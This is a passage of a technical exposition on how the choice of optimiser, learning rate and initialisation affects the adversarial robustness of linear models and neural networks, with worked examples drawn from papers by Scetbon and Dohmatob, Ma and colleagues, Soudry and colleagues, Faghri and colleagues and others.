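On standardised data, gradient descent no longer learns the fragile coordinate last, so stopping early gives no protection. Every point on the path is a multiple of the true weights (1, 10), and the error under attack rises from the first step, so the best stopping time is zero. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that in high dimensions this loss can grow without limit, even under an ordinary L2 attack.

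If the attacker's limit applies to the standardised inputs, the two coordinates are equally hard to attack, and the straight path to the true weights contains the best linear model for every attack size.

Whitening standardises the coordinates and also removes the correlations between them. Gradient descent on whitened data always moves the weights in a straight line from zero to the final solution. Since a classifier's predictions don't change when all its weights grow in proportion, the model makes the same predictions after one step as it does at convergence.

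Whitening helps if the final solution is robust. In the Tsipras model with p = 1, the whitened classifier uses only x₁ from the first step, whereas plain descent relies on the weak features for a long time. Standardising does almost nothing there, because every coordinate already has a variance of about 1. But with x₁ = 0.1y + n and x₂ = n, the final weights are in the fragile direction (10, −10), which whitened descent reaches after one step and plain descent approaches slowly.

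### Matching the scales to the attack

If feature scales act as learning rates, one can choose them for the attack the model must withstand. Scetbon and Dohmatob's GD+ does this by running gradient descent on Mx instead of x, where M is an invertible matrix, and stopping early. Weights v on the transformed input are equivalent to weights Mᵀv on the original input.

Suppose the attacker's changes must stay within an ellipsoid, δᵀBδ ≤ ε². With M = B^(1/2), the transformed perturbation Mδ has Euclidean length at most ε. The attack on the transformed data is therefore an ordinary L2 attack, and the earlier guarantee for early stopping, with its factor of 1.6862, applies. The transformation shrinks the coordinates that the attacker can move far, so gradient descent learns them late.

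In the earlier example with true weights 0.1 and 1, the attacker could move the first coordinate by 5 and the second by 0.05, and the attacked error under plain descent never fell below 0.25. Here M multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10, so their learning rates differ by a factor of 10,000. At effective time 0.1, the weights are 0.0001 and 0.99995 and the attacked error is 0.020. To two significant figures, this is the lowest attacked error any linear model can reach.

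An L∞ limit is a cube, so no matrix can turn it exactly into an L2 limit, which is a ball. The general bound is 1.6862 times the square of a mismatch factor, which measures how much the ratio of the transformed L2 norm to the attack's dual norm varies across weight vectors. For untransformed data and an L∞ attack on d coordinates, the squared factor is d. With 784 pixels, the guarantee is a factor of 1,322, which is too loose to be useful.

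Uncorrelated features allow a much better result. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that for any Lp attack, L∞ included, some choice of learning rates and stopping time comes within a factor of 1.1124 of the lowest possible attacked error. The proof has two steps:

- The attacked error is hard to minimise, so they replace it with (s + ε‖w‖)², where s is the root of the clean squared error and ‖w‖ is the dual norm. This is never smaller than the true value and never more than 1.1124 times as large.
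- With uncorrelated features, the weights that minimise the replacement all lie between zero and the true weights. Descent learns the fraction 1 − exp(−ρτ) of a weight whose speed is ρ, so one can pick each speed to make every weight arrive at its target at the same moment.

The second step limits the theorem's practical use, because setting the learning rates requires already knowing the robust weights. In their demonstration, Scetbon and Dohmatob found those weights by grid search and then chose M to reach them. The theorem proves that suitable learning rates exist, but it doesn't provide a practical training method.

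Even a rough choice of learning rates can help a lot when the strong feature is obvious. In the earlier L∞ example, with one true weight of 1, 10,000 of 0.003 and ε = 0.06, the attacked error under plain gradient descent never fell below 1.09. Multiplying each weak coordinate by 0.01 slows its learning by a factor of 10,000. At effective time 5, the strong weight is 0.993, the weak weights together add 0.015 to the L1 norm, and the attacked error is 0.12.

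For L∞ attacks on uncorrelated features, Scetbon and Dohmatob also give the target weights directly, so one can skip descent after estimating the true weights and the variances. A feature keeps some weight only if its average product with the label exceeds ε times s, the model's typical error. In the example, s is 0.30, so the threshold is 0.018. The weak features have an average product of 0.003, so their weights drop to zero, while the strong feature's weight falls from 1 to 0.982.

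GD+ fails when the transformation suits the data but not the attack. Whitening can fail this way. In the L∞ example the variances are already equal, so whitening changes nothing and the best error on the path stays at 1.09, nine times the lowest possible error. Scetbon and Dohmatob's proof that plain descent can fail under L∞ attacks uses data of this kind, although the ratio in their construction is only about 3 even with a million coordinates. Whitening does work against L∞ attacks when the true weights are all of similar size and no variance is far from the others. No feature is then much more robust than the rest, so the best response to an attack is roughly to shrink all the weights by the same factor.

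### Sign descent and Adam

GD+ fixes the learning rates in advance. Adam, the standard optimiser for many neural networks, sets them during training. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and its update is

new w = w − η × m / √v

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. RMSProp, a related method, uses the current gradient in place of m. Without the averaging, both reduce to sign descent, which changes every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam's first step is always a sign step, because m and √v then have the same size.

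A sign step ignores how strongly each feature correlates with the label. In the Tsipras model with p = 0.7 and 100 weak features, the first plain step gives 70.9% clean accuracy and 59.4% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 0.06. The first sign step gives all 101 features the same weight, so the score for the true label averages 4 when x₁ matches the label and 2 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 10. The attack lowers this score by 6.06. The sign step does worse on both measures, with 63.3% clean accuracy and 39.6% accuracy under attack.

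Sign descent is not always more fragile than plain descent. On the raw wide and narrow coordinates, both weights grow by η per step, so the wide weight reaches its target of 1 when the narrow weight is still at a tenth of its target of 10. Stopping when both weights are 0.85 gives an attacked error of 1.27, slightly below plain descent's best of 1.29. Sign descent also ends at the same solution as plain descent if the loss has a single minimum and the learning rate shrinks towards zero, so lasting differences between the two methods come from directions that the data leave undetermined.

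### Weight in directions the data do not use

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, study such a direction in a model with three inputs. They describe the inputs by three perpendicular patterns, which come from the cosine transform used in image compression:

- the average, (1, 1, 1)/√3, with variance 0.01 and true weight 5
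- the slope, (1, 0, −1)/√2, with variance 0.0025 and true weight 10
- the bend, (1, −2, 1)/√6, with variance 0 and true weight 0

Because the bend never varies, the middle input always equals the mean of the other two. Any weight on the bend gives the same predictions on clean data, but an attacker can add a bend to the input and use that weight to change the prediction.

Plain gradient descent leaves that weight at its starting value because no input contains any bend, so the gradient has no bend component. The same happened with the always-zero features of Suggala and colleagues.

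Sign descent breaks this protection because taking the sign of each entry can create a bend where the gradient had none. Ma and colleagues started from weights of 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02 on the three patterns, with a learning rate of 0.01. They drew 1,000 fresh examples at each step, but exact gradients give nearly the same result and are easy to calculate by hand.

At the start, the gradient for the three inputs is (−0.0465, −0.0288, −0.0111). All three entries are negative, so sign descent raises every input's weight by 0.01. This changes only the average and leaves the slope and bend weights unchanged.

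As the average weight approaches its target, its part of the gradient shrinks, while the slope's part does not. After 112 steps the gradient's third entry turns positive, so sign descent now raises the first two weights and lowers the third. This change, (0.01, 0.01, −0.01), has average, slope and bend components. Each step moves the bend weight by 0.01 × (1 − 2 − 1)/√6 = −0.0082, although the true gradient had no bend component when the third entry changed sign.

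This goes on for 529 steps, until the average weight reaches 5. From then on, the middle entry of the gradient changes sign at every step, and the bend weight alternately rises and falls by 0.0082. The drift stops, but nothing reverses it, because the loss doesn't depend on the bend weight.

| Step | Average weight | Slope weight | Bend weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 112 | 1.95 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
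| 641 | 5.00 | 7.47 | −4.30 |
| 819 | 5.00 | 9.99 | −4.30 |

Once the clean error is practically zero, only the last term of Scetbon and Dohmatob's formula for the attacked error, ε²‖w‖², matters. (Ma and colleagues print the middle term without its square root, but that term vanishes here.) The squared L2 norm is 125.0 for plain descent and 143.3 for sign descent. Their ratio is 1.146, the same as Ma and colleagues measured. In their runs, Adam and RMSProp also ended with a higher attacked error than plain descent, and Adam's average and slope weights followed nearly the same course as sign descent's.

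The gap is wider against an L∞ attack. The L1 norm of the three input weights rises from 17.0 to 20.5, which makes the attacked error about 1.45 times as large. The largest weight falls from 10.0 to 8.2, which is consistent with the tendency of sign methods to find solutions without large individual weights.

The drift occurs even with a smaller learning rate or a start at zero. A smaller rate means smaller steps but proportionally more of them, and they still add up to about √2 times the distance the average weight had left to travel at step 112. But sign descent is faster. It finishes in about 820 steps, while plain descent at the same learning rate needs about 6,900 steps to halve the error in the average weight and 27,700 to halve the error in the slope weight.

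Ma and colleagues' conclusion that plain descent is always more robust than sign descent in this setting depends on their assumption that the weights start near zero. Sign descent's drift of −4.32 is the same wherever the bend weight starts. If that weight started at 4.32, sign descent would bring it almost exactly to zero, while plain descent would leave it unchanged. The result also depends on the choice of axes. If the unused direction were a single input, such as a pixel that is always blank, its gradient would be exactly zero and sign descent would not change its weight either. The drift occurs only when inputs are redundant with one another, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph largely are.

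### Seven image data sets

Ma and colleagues then compared neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp on seven image data sets. They chose each learning rate by validation accuracy from a wide sweep, switched off momentum for SGD, weight decay and batch normalisation, and averaged three runs. Their results for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Optimiser | Clean | Gaussian noise, variance 0.007 | L2 attack, ε = 0.1 | L∞ attack, ε = 1/255 | Reported average of the three perturbed accuracies |
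|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.2 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Adam | 90.7 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 50.6 | 57.7 |
| RMSProp | 90.5 | 61.5 | 60.1 | 47.9 | 56.5 |

SGD has the highest average on all seven data sets, but this average combines accuracy under random noise and under attacks. On CIFAR-10, Adam is 10 points behind SGD under noise and about 3 points behind under the two attacks, so most of its deficit comes from the noise. The attacks separate the optimisers more clearly on other data sets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, an L2 attack of size 0.5 leaves SGD with 24.3% accuracy and Adam with 6.0%. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, both adaptive methods slightly outperform SGD under the weakest L2 attack when any of the model's top five guesses counts as correct.

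Two further experiments connect the networks to the three-input model. In the first, removing more than half of the cosine patterns from the training images, either the faintest or the finest, hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test images, so photographs contain many directions that a classifier doesn't need. The second added noise to one band of patterns at a time. Noise in the coarsest band hurt all three kinds of network about equally. As the bands got finer, the noise soon stopped affecting the SGD networks but still hurt the others, quite badly on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the adaptive methods leave more weight on fine patterns, but not that the sign mechanism is the cause.

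The paper's proposed measure of fragility fits the results less well. For a linear model, the norm of the weights limits how fast the score can change. For a network, the measure is the product of a similar limit for each layer. This product is lowest for SGD on every data set, but on CIFAR-100 it is only about 4% lower for SGD than for Adam (40.4 versus 41.9), while average perturbed accuracy is 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam. The product is only a loose upper bound on the network's true sensitivity, so it can't explain much of the difference in accuracy.

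Ma (2025) repeats the finding in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* and explains why it matters in practice. Many systems are not trained for robustness because of the cost, so any robustness they have comes from ordinary training.

### When Adam finds the better boundary

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that Adam resists simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn a simple rule when a more complex one would work better.

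The main example has two input coordinates and three clusters of points. In one setting, the positive class has clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative class has one centred at (−0.375, 0). The best boundary between the classes bends around the negative cluster. A linear model's boundary is straight, so the example uses a network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit responds only to inputs on one side of a line.

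For a unit that supports the positive class, the upper and lower clusters pull in opposite vertical directions and mostly cancel, while their horizontal pulls add up. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the unit mainly in the horizontal direction. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple linear loss and very small steps, every unit ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the boundary is a straight vertical line. Sign descent makes the small vertical pull as large as the horizontal one. Each unit then ends on one of two diagonals, depending on whether it started tilted upwards or downwards, and the boundary bends.

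The gain in clean accuracy is small, 0.3 to 0.6 points in two of the paper's finite-sample runs. In a very wide network, sign descent produces a bent boundary, 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which is 0.308 from the nearest cluster centre, compared with 0.225 for the straight boundary. An L2 attacker therefore has to move a typical positive example about a third further to cross the bent boundary, so sign descent gives the more robust classifier in this example.

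On real data, Vasudeva and colleagues tested how SGD and Adam handle misleading cues. In one task they put a coloured patch in the corner of each handwritten digit, matched its colour to the label in training and swapped the colours in testing. Accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. In another task, each image combined a digit that matched the label 95% of the time with a photograph that always matched it. On the group of test images where the networks did worst, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, so the Adam networks had learned more about the photographs, even where they did not use that information. Adam also did better on four standard benchmarks of this kind, with the learning rate, momentum and weight decay tuned for both methods. These experiments did not include adversarial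 attacks, so the gains, like those from spectral decoupling, are only indirect evidence about resistance to attacks.

The two sets of results are compatible because both follow from the way sign descent, and Adam to a lesser degree, enlarges the small components of the gradient. In the three-input model, the classifier doesn't need those components, since the average and the slope already determine the label, so enlarging them only makes it more vulnerable to attack. In the three-cluster model, the small component is the vertical position, which a nonlinear network can use to move its boundary away from the data.

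Photographs probably contain both directions that carry no information about the label and faint features that help predict it but that small changes can overturn. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, Adam had slightly higher clean accuracy than SGD on six of the seven data sets, by between 0.3 and 1.5 points, and lower average accuracy under perturbation on all seven. Weight on the uninformative directions would explain Adam's lower accuracy under perturbation but not its higher clean accuracy. Greater use of the faint features would explain both.

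## Where training ends and which attacks the result withstands

Gradient descent converges to particular weights under squared loss, but it may never do so under logistic loss. If the training data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right, then doubling that classifier's weights always lowers the logistic loss, so training makes the weights grow without limit. The direction of the weight vector still converges, and predictions depend only on that direction.

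### The maximum-margin theorem

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent on separable data the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder

Here ŵ is the weight vector with the smallest L2 norm that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its true label. The remainder grows no faster than ln ln t, and for almost every data set it stays bounded. The direction of w(t) therefore approaches that of ŵ.

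The distance from an example to the decision boundary is its score divided by the L2 norm of the weights. Among all vectors with scores of at least 1, the shortest one puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. That distance is the L2 margin, so gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin separator, which is also the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine. The result holds for any starting weights and any learning rate below a stability limit. (If the constant b is trained as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, it counts towards the length, and the result differs slightly from the usual support vector machine.)

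As in gradient starvation, the factor that multiplies an example's gradient shrinks as its score grows. It is about 150 times as large at a score of 5 as at a score of 10. Once the weights have doubled, those scores become 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, still move the weights. The weight vector then becomes a positive combination of those examples, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

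Convergence is slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/ln t.

### An objection to the linear account

The dual-norm formula implies that a classifier keeps all its correct training predictions until ε reaches the smallest score divided by the dual norm of the weights. This ratio is the margin in the attack norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) states this as a lemma taken from the older field of robust optimisation. Maximising the margin is the same problem as minimising the dual norm of the weights with all scores at least 1, and the same as maximising the ε that the classifier withstands on the training points.

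For L2 attacks, then, gradient descent converges toward the most robust linear classifier, at least on the training points. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that linear theory cannot explain why trained networks are fragile, and they attribute the fragility to simplicity bias. In one of their data sets, two coordinates each predict the label perfectly, but one needs a single threshold and the other needs two. They prove that a network with one hidden layer relies almost entirely on the single-threshold coordinate, even when using both would give a much larger margin. They also ran the digit-and-photograph experiments mentioned earlier.

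A maximum margin does not guarantee robustness. The largest available margin can be small, and the theorem does not cover data that no linear classifier separates, such as the Tsipras model with p = 0.7. Even when the data are separable and the margin is large, the trained classifier can be fragile in three ways.

### A large margin in the wrong norm

Suppose a model is trained on two points, v with label +1 and −v with label −1. The vector v is a 1 followed by 900 entries of 0.1. Every gradient step from zero is a multiple of v, so the direction of the weights doesn't change after the first step. With weights equal to v, the score on v is 1 + 900 × 0.01 = 10 and the L2 norm of the weights is √10. The classifier therefore withstands any L2 attack smaller than 10/√10 = 3.16, and no linear classifier does better.

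The L1 norm of the same weights is 1 + 900 × 0.1 = 91, so an L∞ attack needs a size of only 10/91 ≈ 0.11. A classifier that uses the first coordinate alone withstands attacks up to size 1 in either norm. Compared with that classifier, the one gradient descent finds has the same clean accuracy and withstands L2 attacks about three times as large, but L∞ attacks only about one-ninth as large.

This is the same division of credit as in the earlier example with 200 redundant copies. It answers the objection for L∞ attacks but does not explain fragility to L2 attacks.

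### A large margin on the wrong points

The margin is measured on the training examples, and new inputs may lie much closer to the boundary. Suppose one coordinate equals 10y, another 10,000 contain independent noise with variance 1, and there are 100 training examples. Each example's noise vector has length about 100 and is nearly perpendicular to the others.

The maximum-margin separator uses these vectors to memorise the examples. It gives the informative coordinate a weight of 0.05 and spreads weights with an L2 norm of 0.05 over the noise. Each training example gets half its score of 1 from the informative coordinate and half from its own noise. The L2 norm of all the weights is 0.0707, so the training examples lie 1/0.0707 = 14.1 from the boundary. They would lie 10 from it if the classifier used only the informative coordinate.

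On a new input, the memorised noise contributes nothing to the score on average, so the score drops to about 0.5. The average distance from the decision boundary drops to 7.1, less than the 10 that the informative coordinate alone would give. Both classifiers get almost every new input right, but the one with the larger training margin is less robust on new inputs, even in the norm that gradient descent optimises. The gap is far larger under L∞ attacks because the noise weights have an L1 norm of about 4. An attack of size 0.12 changes the classification of a typical new input, while without the noise weights it would take an attack of size 10.

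The first gradient step already has this direction, so slow convergence doesn't contribute to the fragility. That fragility comes from coordinates that don't predict the label at all, as in the examples of Suggala and colleagues. More data would help, since with 1,000 training examples new inputs would lie roughly 9.5 from the boundary.

### A large margin that arrives too late

The classifier can also stay fragile for any realistic training time even when its limit is robust in every respect. For example, suppose there are two training points, both with label +1. The first is a 1 followed by 10,000 entries of 0.03, and the second is a 1 followed by 10,000 entries of −0.01. A point's value on the pooled direction is the sum of its weak coordinates divided by 100, which is 3 for the first point and −1 for the second.

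The shortest weight vector that gives both points a score of at least 1 has a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on all the others. Gradient descent therefore approaches a classifier that withstands attacks of size up to 1 in both norms.

On the way there, the first point pushes the pooled weight up and the second pushes it down. The second has the lower score and hence the larger gradient, and the two balance when its gradient factor is three times the other's. That happens at a pooled weight of ln(3)/4 = 0.27, where the weight then stays. Only the first weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t − 0.13 with a learning rate of 1. The pooled weight becomes negligible by comparison, but it never shrinks:

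| Steps | First weight | Pooled weight | L2 attack withstood | L∞ attack withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 6.8 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 10⁶ | 13.7 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 10¹² | 27.5 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| no limit | grows without limit | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |

A pooled weight of 0.27 consists of 10,000 weights of 0.0027, so it adds 27 to the L1 norm. The model needs a first weight of about 250 to withstand an L∞ attack of size 0.9, and reaching that weight takes more than 10¹⁰⁸ steps. For L2 attacks, 1,000 steps are nearly enough.

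Theoretical results are consistent with this contrast. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that approaching the maximum-margin direction takes a number of steps exponential in the required accuracy. He also cites Shamir's proof that gradient descent gets a good L2 margin on most of the training examples much sooner. Slow convergence is therefore a strong explanation for fragility to L∞ attacks, since a small error in direction can have a large L1 norm, but a weak one for fragility to L2 attacks.

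It is hard to tell from the training loss that the direction is still changing, and the loss on held-out data can be misleading. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one held-out example, the loss on that example grows with the weights, so the total held-out loss eventually rises like ln t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between passes 50 and 4,000 over the data, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise using the error rate to decide when to stop. Neither the loss nor the error rate measures robustness, and in the two-point example the training error is zero after a few steps.

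### Other algorithms maximise other margins

Gradient descent is one member of a family called steepest descent. Each method in the family chooses the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, and the methods differ in the norm they use to measure the step:

- Under the L2 norm, the best step follows the gradient, which is ordinary gradient descent.
- Under the L∞ norm, a step may change every weight equally for the price of one, so the best step follows the signs of the gradient. This is sign descent, except that its step length shrinks with the L1 norm of the gradient.
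- Under the L1 norm, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) that, on separable data, each method maximises the ratio of the smallest score to the size of the weights, measured in that method's own norm. The proof uses the exponential loss, exp(−y w·x), which behaves like the logistic loss at high scores, and requires bounded steps.

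Keeping the weights small in one norm protects against attacks measured in the dual norm. Coordinate descent therefore protects against L∞ attacks, since it keeps the L1 norm of the weights small. Sign descent keeps the largest weight small, which protects against L1 attacks, where a few coordinates can change by a lot. Many papers name a margin after the norm of the weights, so their "L∞ margin" for sign descent is a distance in L1 norm.

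On the points v and −v, all three methods reach their final direction in one step. The attacks they withstand are:

| Method | Direction of the weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1, then 900 × 0.1 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.11 |
| Sign descent | 1, then 900 × 1 | 91 | 3.03 | 0.10 |
| Coordinate descent | 1, then 900 × 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method performs best in one column. Sign descent is slightly worse than gradient descent against L∞ attacks, as in the three-input model of Ma and colleagues. An algorithm that favours the robust coordinate here has to leave most weights unchanged.

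Coordinate descent on the exponential loss is equivalent to AdaBoost, a long-studied method that builds a classifier by adding one simple rule at a time. The bound on the step size matters here because, as Gunasekar and colleagues point out, choosing the best possible step length each time can make the steps unbounded and lead to a different direction.

Adaptive methods are less predictable. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the limit of AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, can depend on the learning rate and the starting weights. AdaGrad divides each gradient by the root of the sum of its past squares, and because these sums stay finite, the effect of the early steps never disappears. Soudry and colleagues found in a two-dimensional example that two million passes of Adam did not lead to the L2 maximum-margin separator, although gradient descent approached it. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026),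 in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, cite later proofs that Adam maximises the same margin as sign descent. In its subtitle, *Watch Your Step* (2026) ties this bias to the learning rate schedule.

None of these results carries over directly to squared loss. When many weight vectors fit the data exactly, gradient descent on squared loss ends at the one closest to its starting weights in L2 norm. Steepest descent in another norm does not always end at the closest solution in that norm, even with infinitely small steps, and Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points. The result is simpler for logistic loss because the weights keep growing, so the starting values and early steps eventually become negligible by comparison.

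### Robustness from the choice of optimiser

Faghri and colleagues concluded that choosing the right optimiser can produce the most robust linear classifier for a given attack, without adversarial training. They tested this on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than examples, and measured the largest attack under which each classifier still got every training point right.

The results matched the theory. Coordinate descent was best against L∞ attacks, gradient descent against L2 attacks and sign descent against L1 attacks. Adding a very small penalty on the corresponding norm of the weights worked equally well. The differences between methods grew with the number of dimensions per example, which makes sense because more dimensions leave more ways to fit the same data.

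Adversarial training found the most robust classifier only when Faghri and colleagues used exactly the right attack size, which they had to search for. The penalty needed no search because any sufficiently small coefficient worked. This advantage did not extend to deep networks. On CIFAR-10, they tried a standard method that adds a robustness penalty to the loss, and robustness fell as they made the coefficient smaller.

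They also showed that rewriting a linear model changes which solution gradient descent favours. A linear convolutional network applies several filters in a row with no nonlinearity between them, so it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. But gradient descent on the filters of a two-layer network minimises the L1 norm of the weights' frequency components instead of the L2 norm of the weights. The resulting classifier is the most robust against attacks that limit the change at each frequency. In their experiment, the network approached this solution slowly.

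These findings contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that linearity itself makes models vulnerable. A linear model can be as robust as its data allow. But Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies only near the training points, and their synthetic experiments measured robustness on those points. In the example with memorised noise, that measure would score the wrong classifier higher. Their approach also requires knowing the attack norm in advance, since the table above shows how much robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to another.

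### Large learning rates in logistic regression

With squared loss, a learning rate above 2/λmax makes training diverge. Logistic regression on separable data has no such limit. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved that gradient descent with any constant learning rate drives the loss to zero and approaches the same maximum-margin direction, though the loss may oscillate at first. When they trained a classifier on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 8s, the loss oscillated at learning rates of 0.1 and above and fell steadily at 0.01.

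Their proof separates the weights into a part along the maximum-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it. The first part grows like ln t, while the second converges to a fixed vector that does not depend on the learning rate, like the pooled weight of 0.27 above. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the data and all contribute to the separator, though Wu and colleagues suspect that this assumption is unnecessary.

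Large steps are safe under logistic loss because an example never contributes more than its own length to the gradient, however wrong the prediction. The exponential loss has no such cap. Wu and colleagues compare the two on the points (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), both with label +1, where 0.2 stands for any value below 0.25. Suppose the weights start at (0, 1), the losses of the two points are summed, and the learning rate is 4. Under exponential loss, the second weight goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 10,900, and it keeps changing sign and growing. Under logistic loss, it goes from 1 to −0.85, 0.74 and −0.65, and shrinks towards zero.

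The learning rate can affect robustness in practice even when the limit is the same. With a learning rate of 100 instead of 1, the first step in the example with 10,000 weak coordinates gives weights of 50 on the first coordinate and 50 on the pooled direction, which puts the second point exactly on the boundary. The second step corrects this by changing the weights to 75 and 25. The two points then have scores of 150 and 50, which are so high that the next step changes the weights by only about 10⁻²⁰.

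Training has effectively stopped at a classifier that withstands an L∞ attack of size 0.019. With a learning rate of 1, the classifier after 1,000 steps withstood an attack ten times larger. The theorem still holds, but removing the excess pooled weight would take more than 10⁴¹ steps. This is consistent with the bounds of Wu and colleagues, because the constants in those bounds can grow exponentially with the learning rate.

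Large steps are an advantage if only the loss matters. Feng and Paudice describe later work showing that the loss decreases monotonically after a transition time, and that accepting the unstable phase before it lets the loss fall like 1/T² in T steps instead of 1/T. In the example, two large steps bring the training loss to about 10⁻²² but leave a quarter of the total weight, by L2 components, on the fragile direction, so a low loss is not evidence of a good direction. Feng and Paudice's own results concern adversarial training, which changes the limiting direction.

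### Diagonal linear networks

The learning rate can change the final solution once a model writes each weight as a product of trained numbers. The simplest case is a diagonal linear network. It computes an ordinary linear score, but each weight has the form

wᵢ = gᵢ² − hᵢ²

and gradient descent changes gᵢ and hᵢ. (The difference of two squares lets the weight take either sign.) If both start at α, the weight starts at zero. Its speed is proportional to gᵢ² + hᵢ² as well as to the usual gradient, so a weight that has begun to grow also speeds up. The model sets a separate learning rate for each coordinate, in effect, and the largest coordinates pull ahead.

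On the points v and −v with squared loss and very small steps, the weight of a coordinate with value vᵢ is 2α² sinh(vᵢS). The quantity S is the same for all coordinates and grows until the score reaches 1. For small S, sinh(vᵢS) is close to vᵢS, and the weights are proportional to v, as in plain gradient descent. For large S it grows exponentially, and the first coordinate takes over:

| Starting value α | Share of the score from the first coordinate | L2 attack withstood | L∞ attack withstood |
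|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 2.44 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training from large starting values therefore gives the solution with the smallest L2 norm, while training from small ones gives nearly the solution with the smallest L1 norm, which is the most robust to L∞ attacks. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that deep diagonal networks, which multiply more than two numbers per weight, minimise a modified L1 norm as the starting values shrink to zero.

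Larger steps change the final weights. At α = 0.1, the first coordinate's share of the score falls from 35% for very small steps to 29% at a learning rate of 0.25 and 24% at 0.5. The largest L∞ attack that the model withstands falls from 0.146 to 0.135 and 0.128. All three models fit the data exactly. A plain linear model trained from zero, by contrast, would end at the same weights for any learning rate at which training converges.

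Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, give a general form of this effect for squared loss and any number of layers. They prove that gradient descent with finite steps ends where infinitely small steps would have ended from slightly shifted starting values, with the shift at most proportional to the largest learning rate. Earlier results for more than two layers needed exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors. Their theorem limits the learning rate, but in their experiments training also converged above that limit.

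The shift need not be harmful. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent, and in two-layer networks the sampling of examples can reverse the effect. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) argues that sampling noise improves the solution, and *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) examines how that noise interacts with large steps. A summary in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) says that when only a few coordinates matter, large steps can help stochastic gradient descent and hurt full-data gradient descent. The example above has only one distinct data point up to sign, so it can show only the harm.

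With logistic loss, the starting values lose their influence if training continues indefinitely. A two-layer diagonal network then favours a small L1 norm whatever its starting values, and deeper ones favour even sparser weights. But Vardi points out that this can fail at any loss reached in practice. If training stops at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, say, and the starting values are large relative to that target, the network still has the L2 bias of plain gradient descent. Small starting values slow gradient descent, because the gradients of a deep product nearly vanish when all its factors are close to zero. Jacobs and colleagues show that sign descent leaves this region much faster than gradient descent, and that the solution it then finds depends on the network's depth.

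## How adversarial training changes the gradient

Unlike all the training methods so far, which minimise the ordinary loss, adversarial training minimises a loss that depends on the attacker. At every step it gives each training input the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss under the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed inputs. For a linear model this perturbation has a simple formula, so we can work out its effect on each weight.

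### The attacked loss

Since an L∞ attack takes ε‖w‖₁ off the score for the true label, the logistic loss on an attacked example is

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

and a gradient descent step adds to the weights η times the average of

(yx − ε sign(w)) / (1 + exp(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁))

Adversarial training subtracts ε from the gradient's numerator where the weight is positive and adds ε where it is negative. It also computes the denominator from the attacked score instead of the clean one, so an example that the attacker can flip keeps a large gradient even if the model classifies the clean version confidently.

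Feng and Paudice follow the usual convention that sign(0) = 0, so when the weights start at zero, adversarial training takes the same first step as ordinary training and differs only from the second step on. In the Tsipras model with p = 0.7 and 10,000 weak features, that first step produces a classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy and 0.2% accuracy under an attack of size 0.06.

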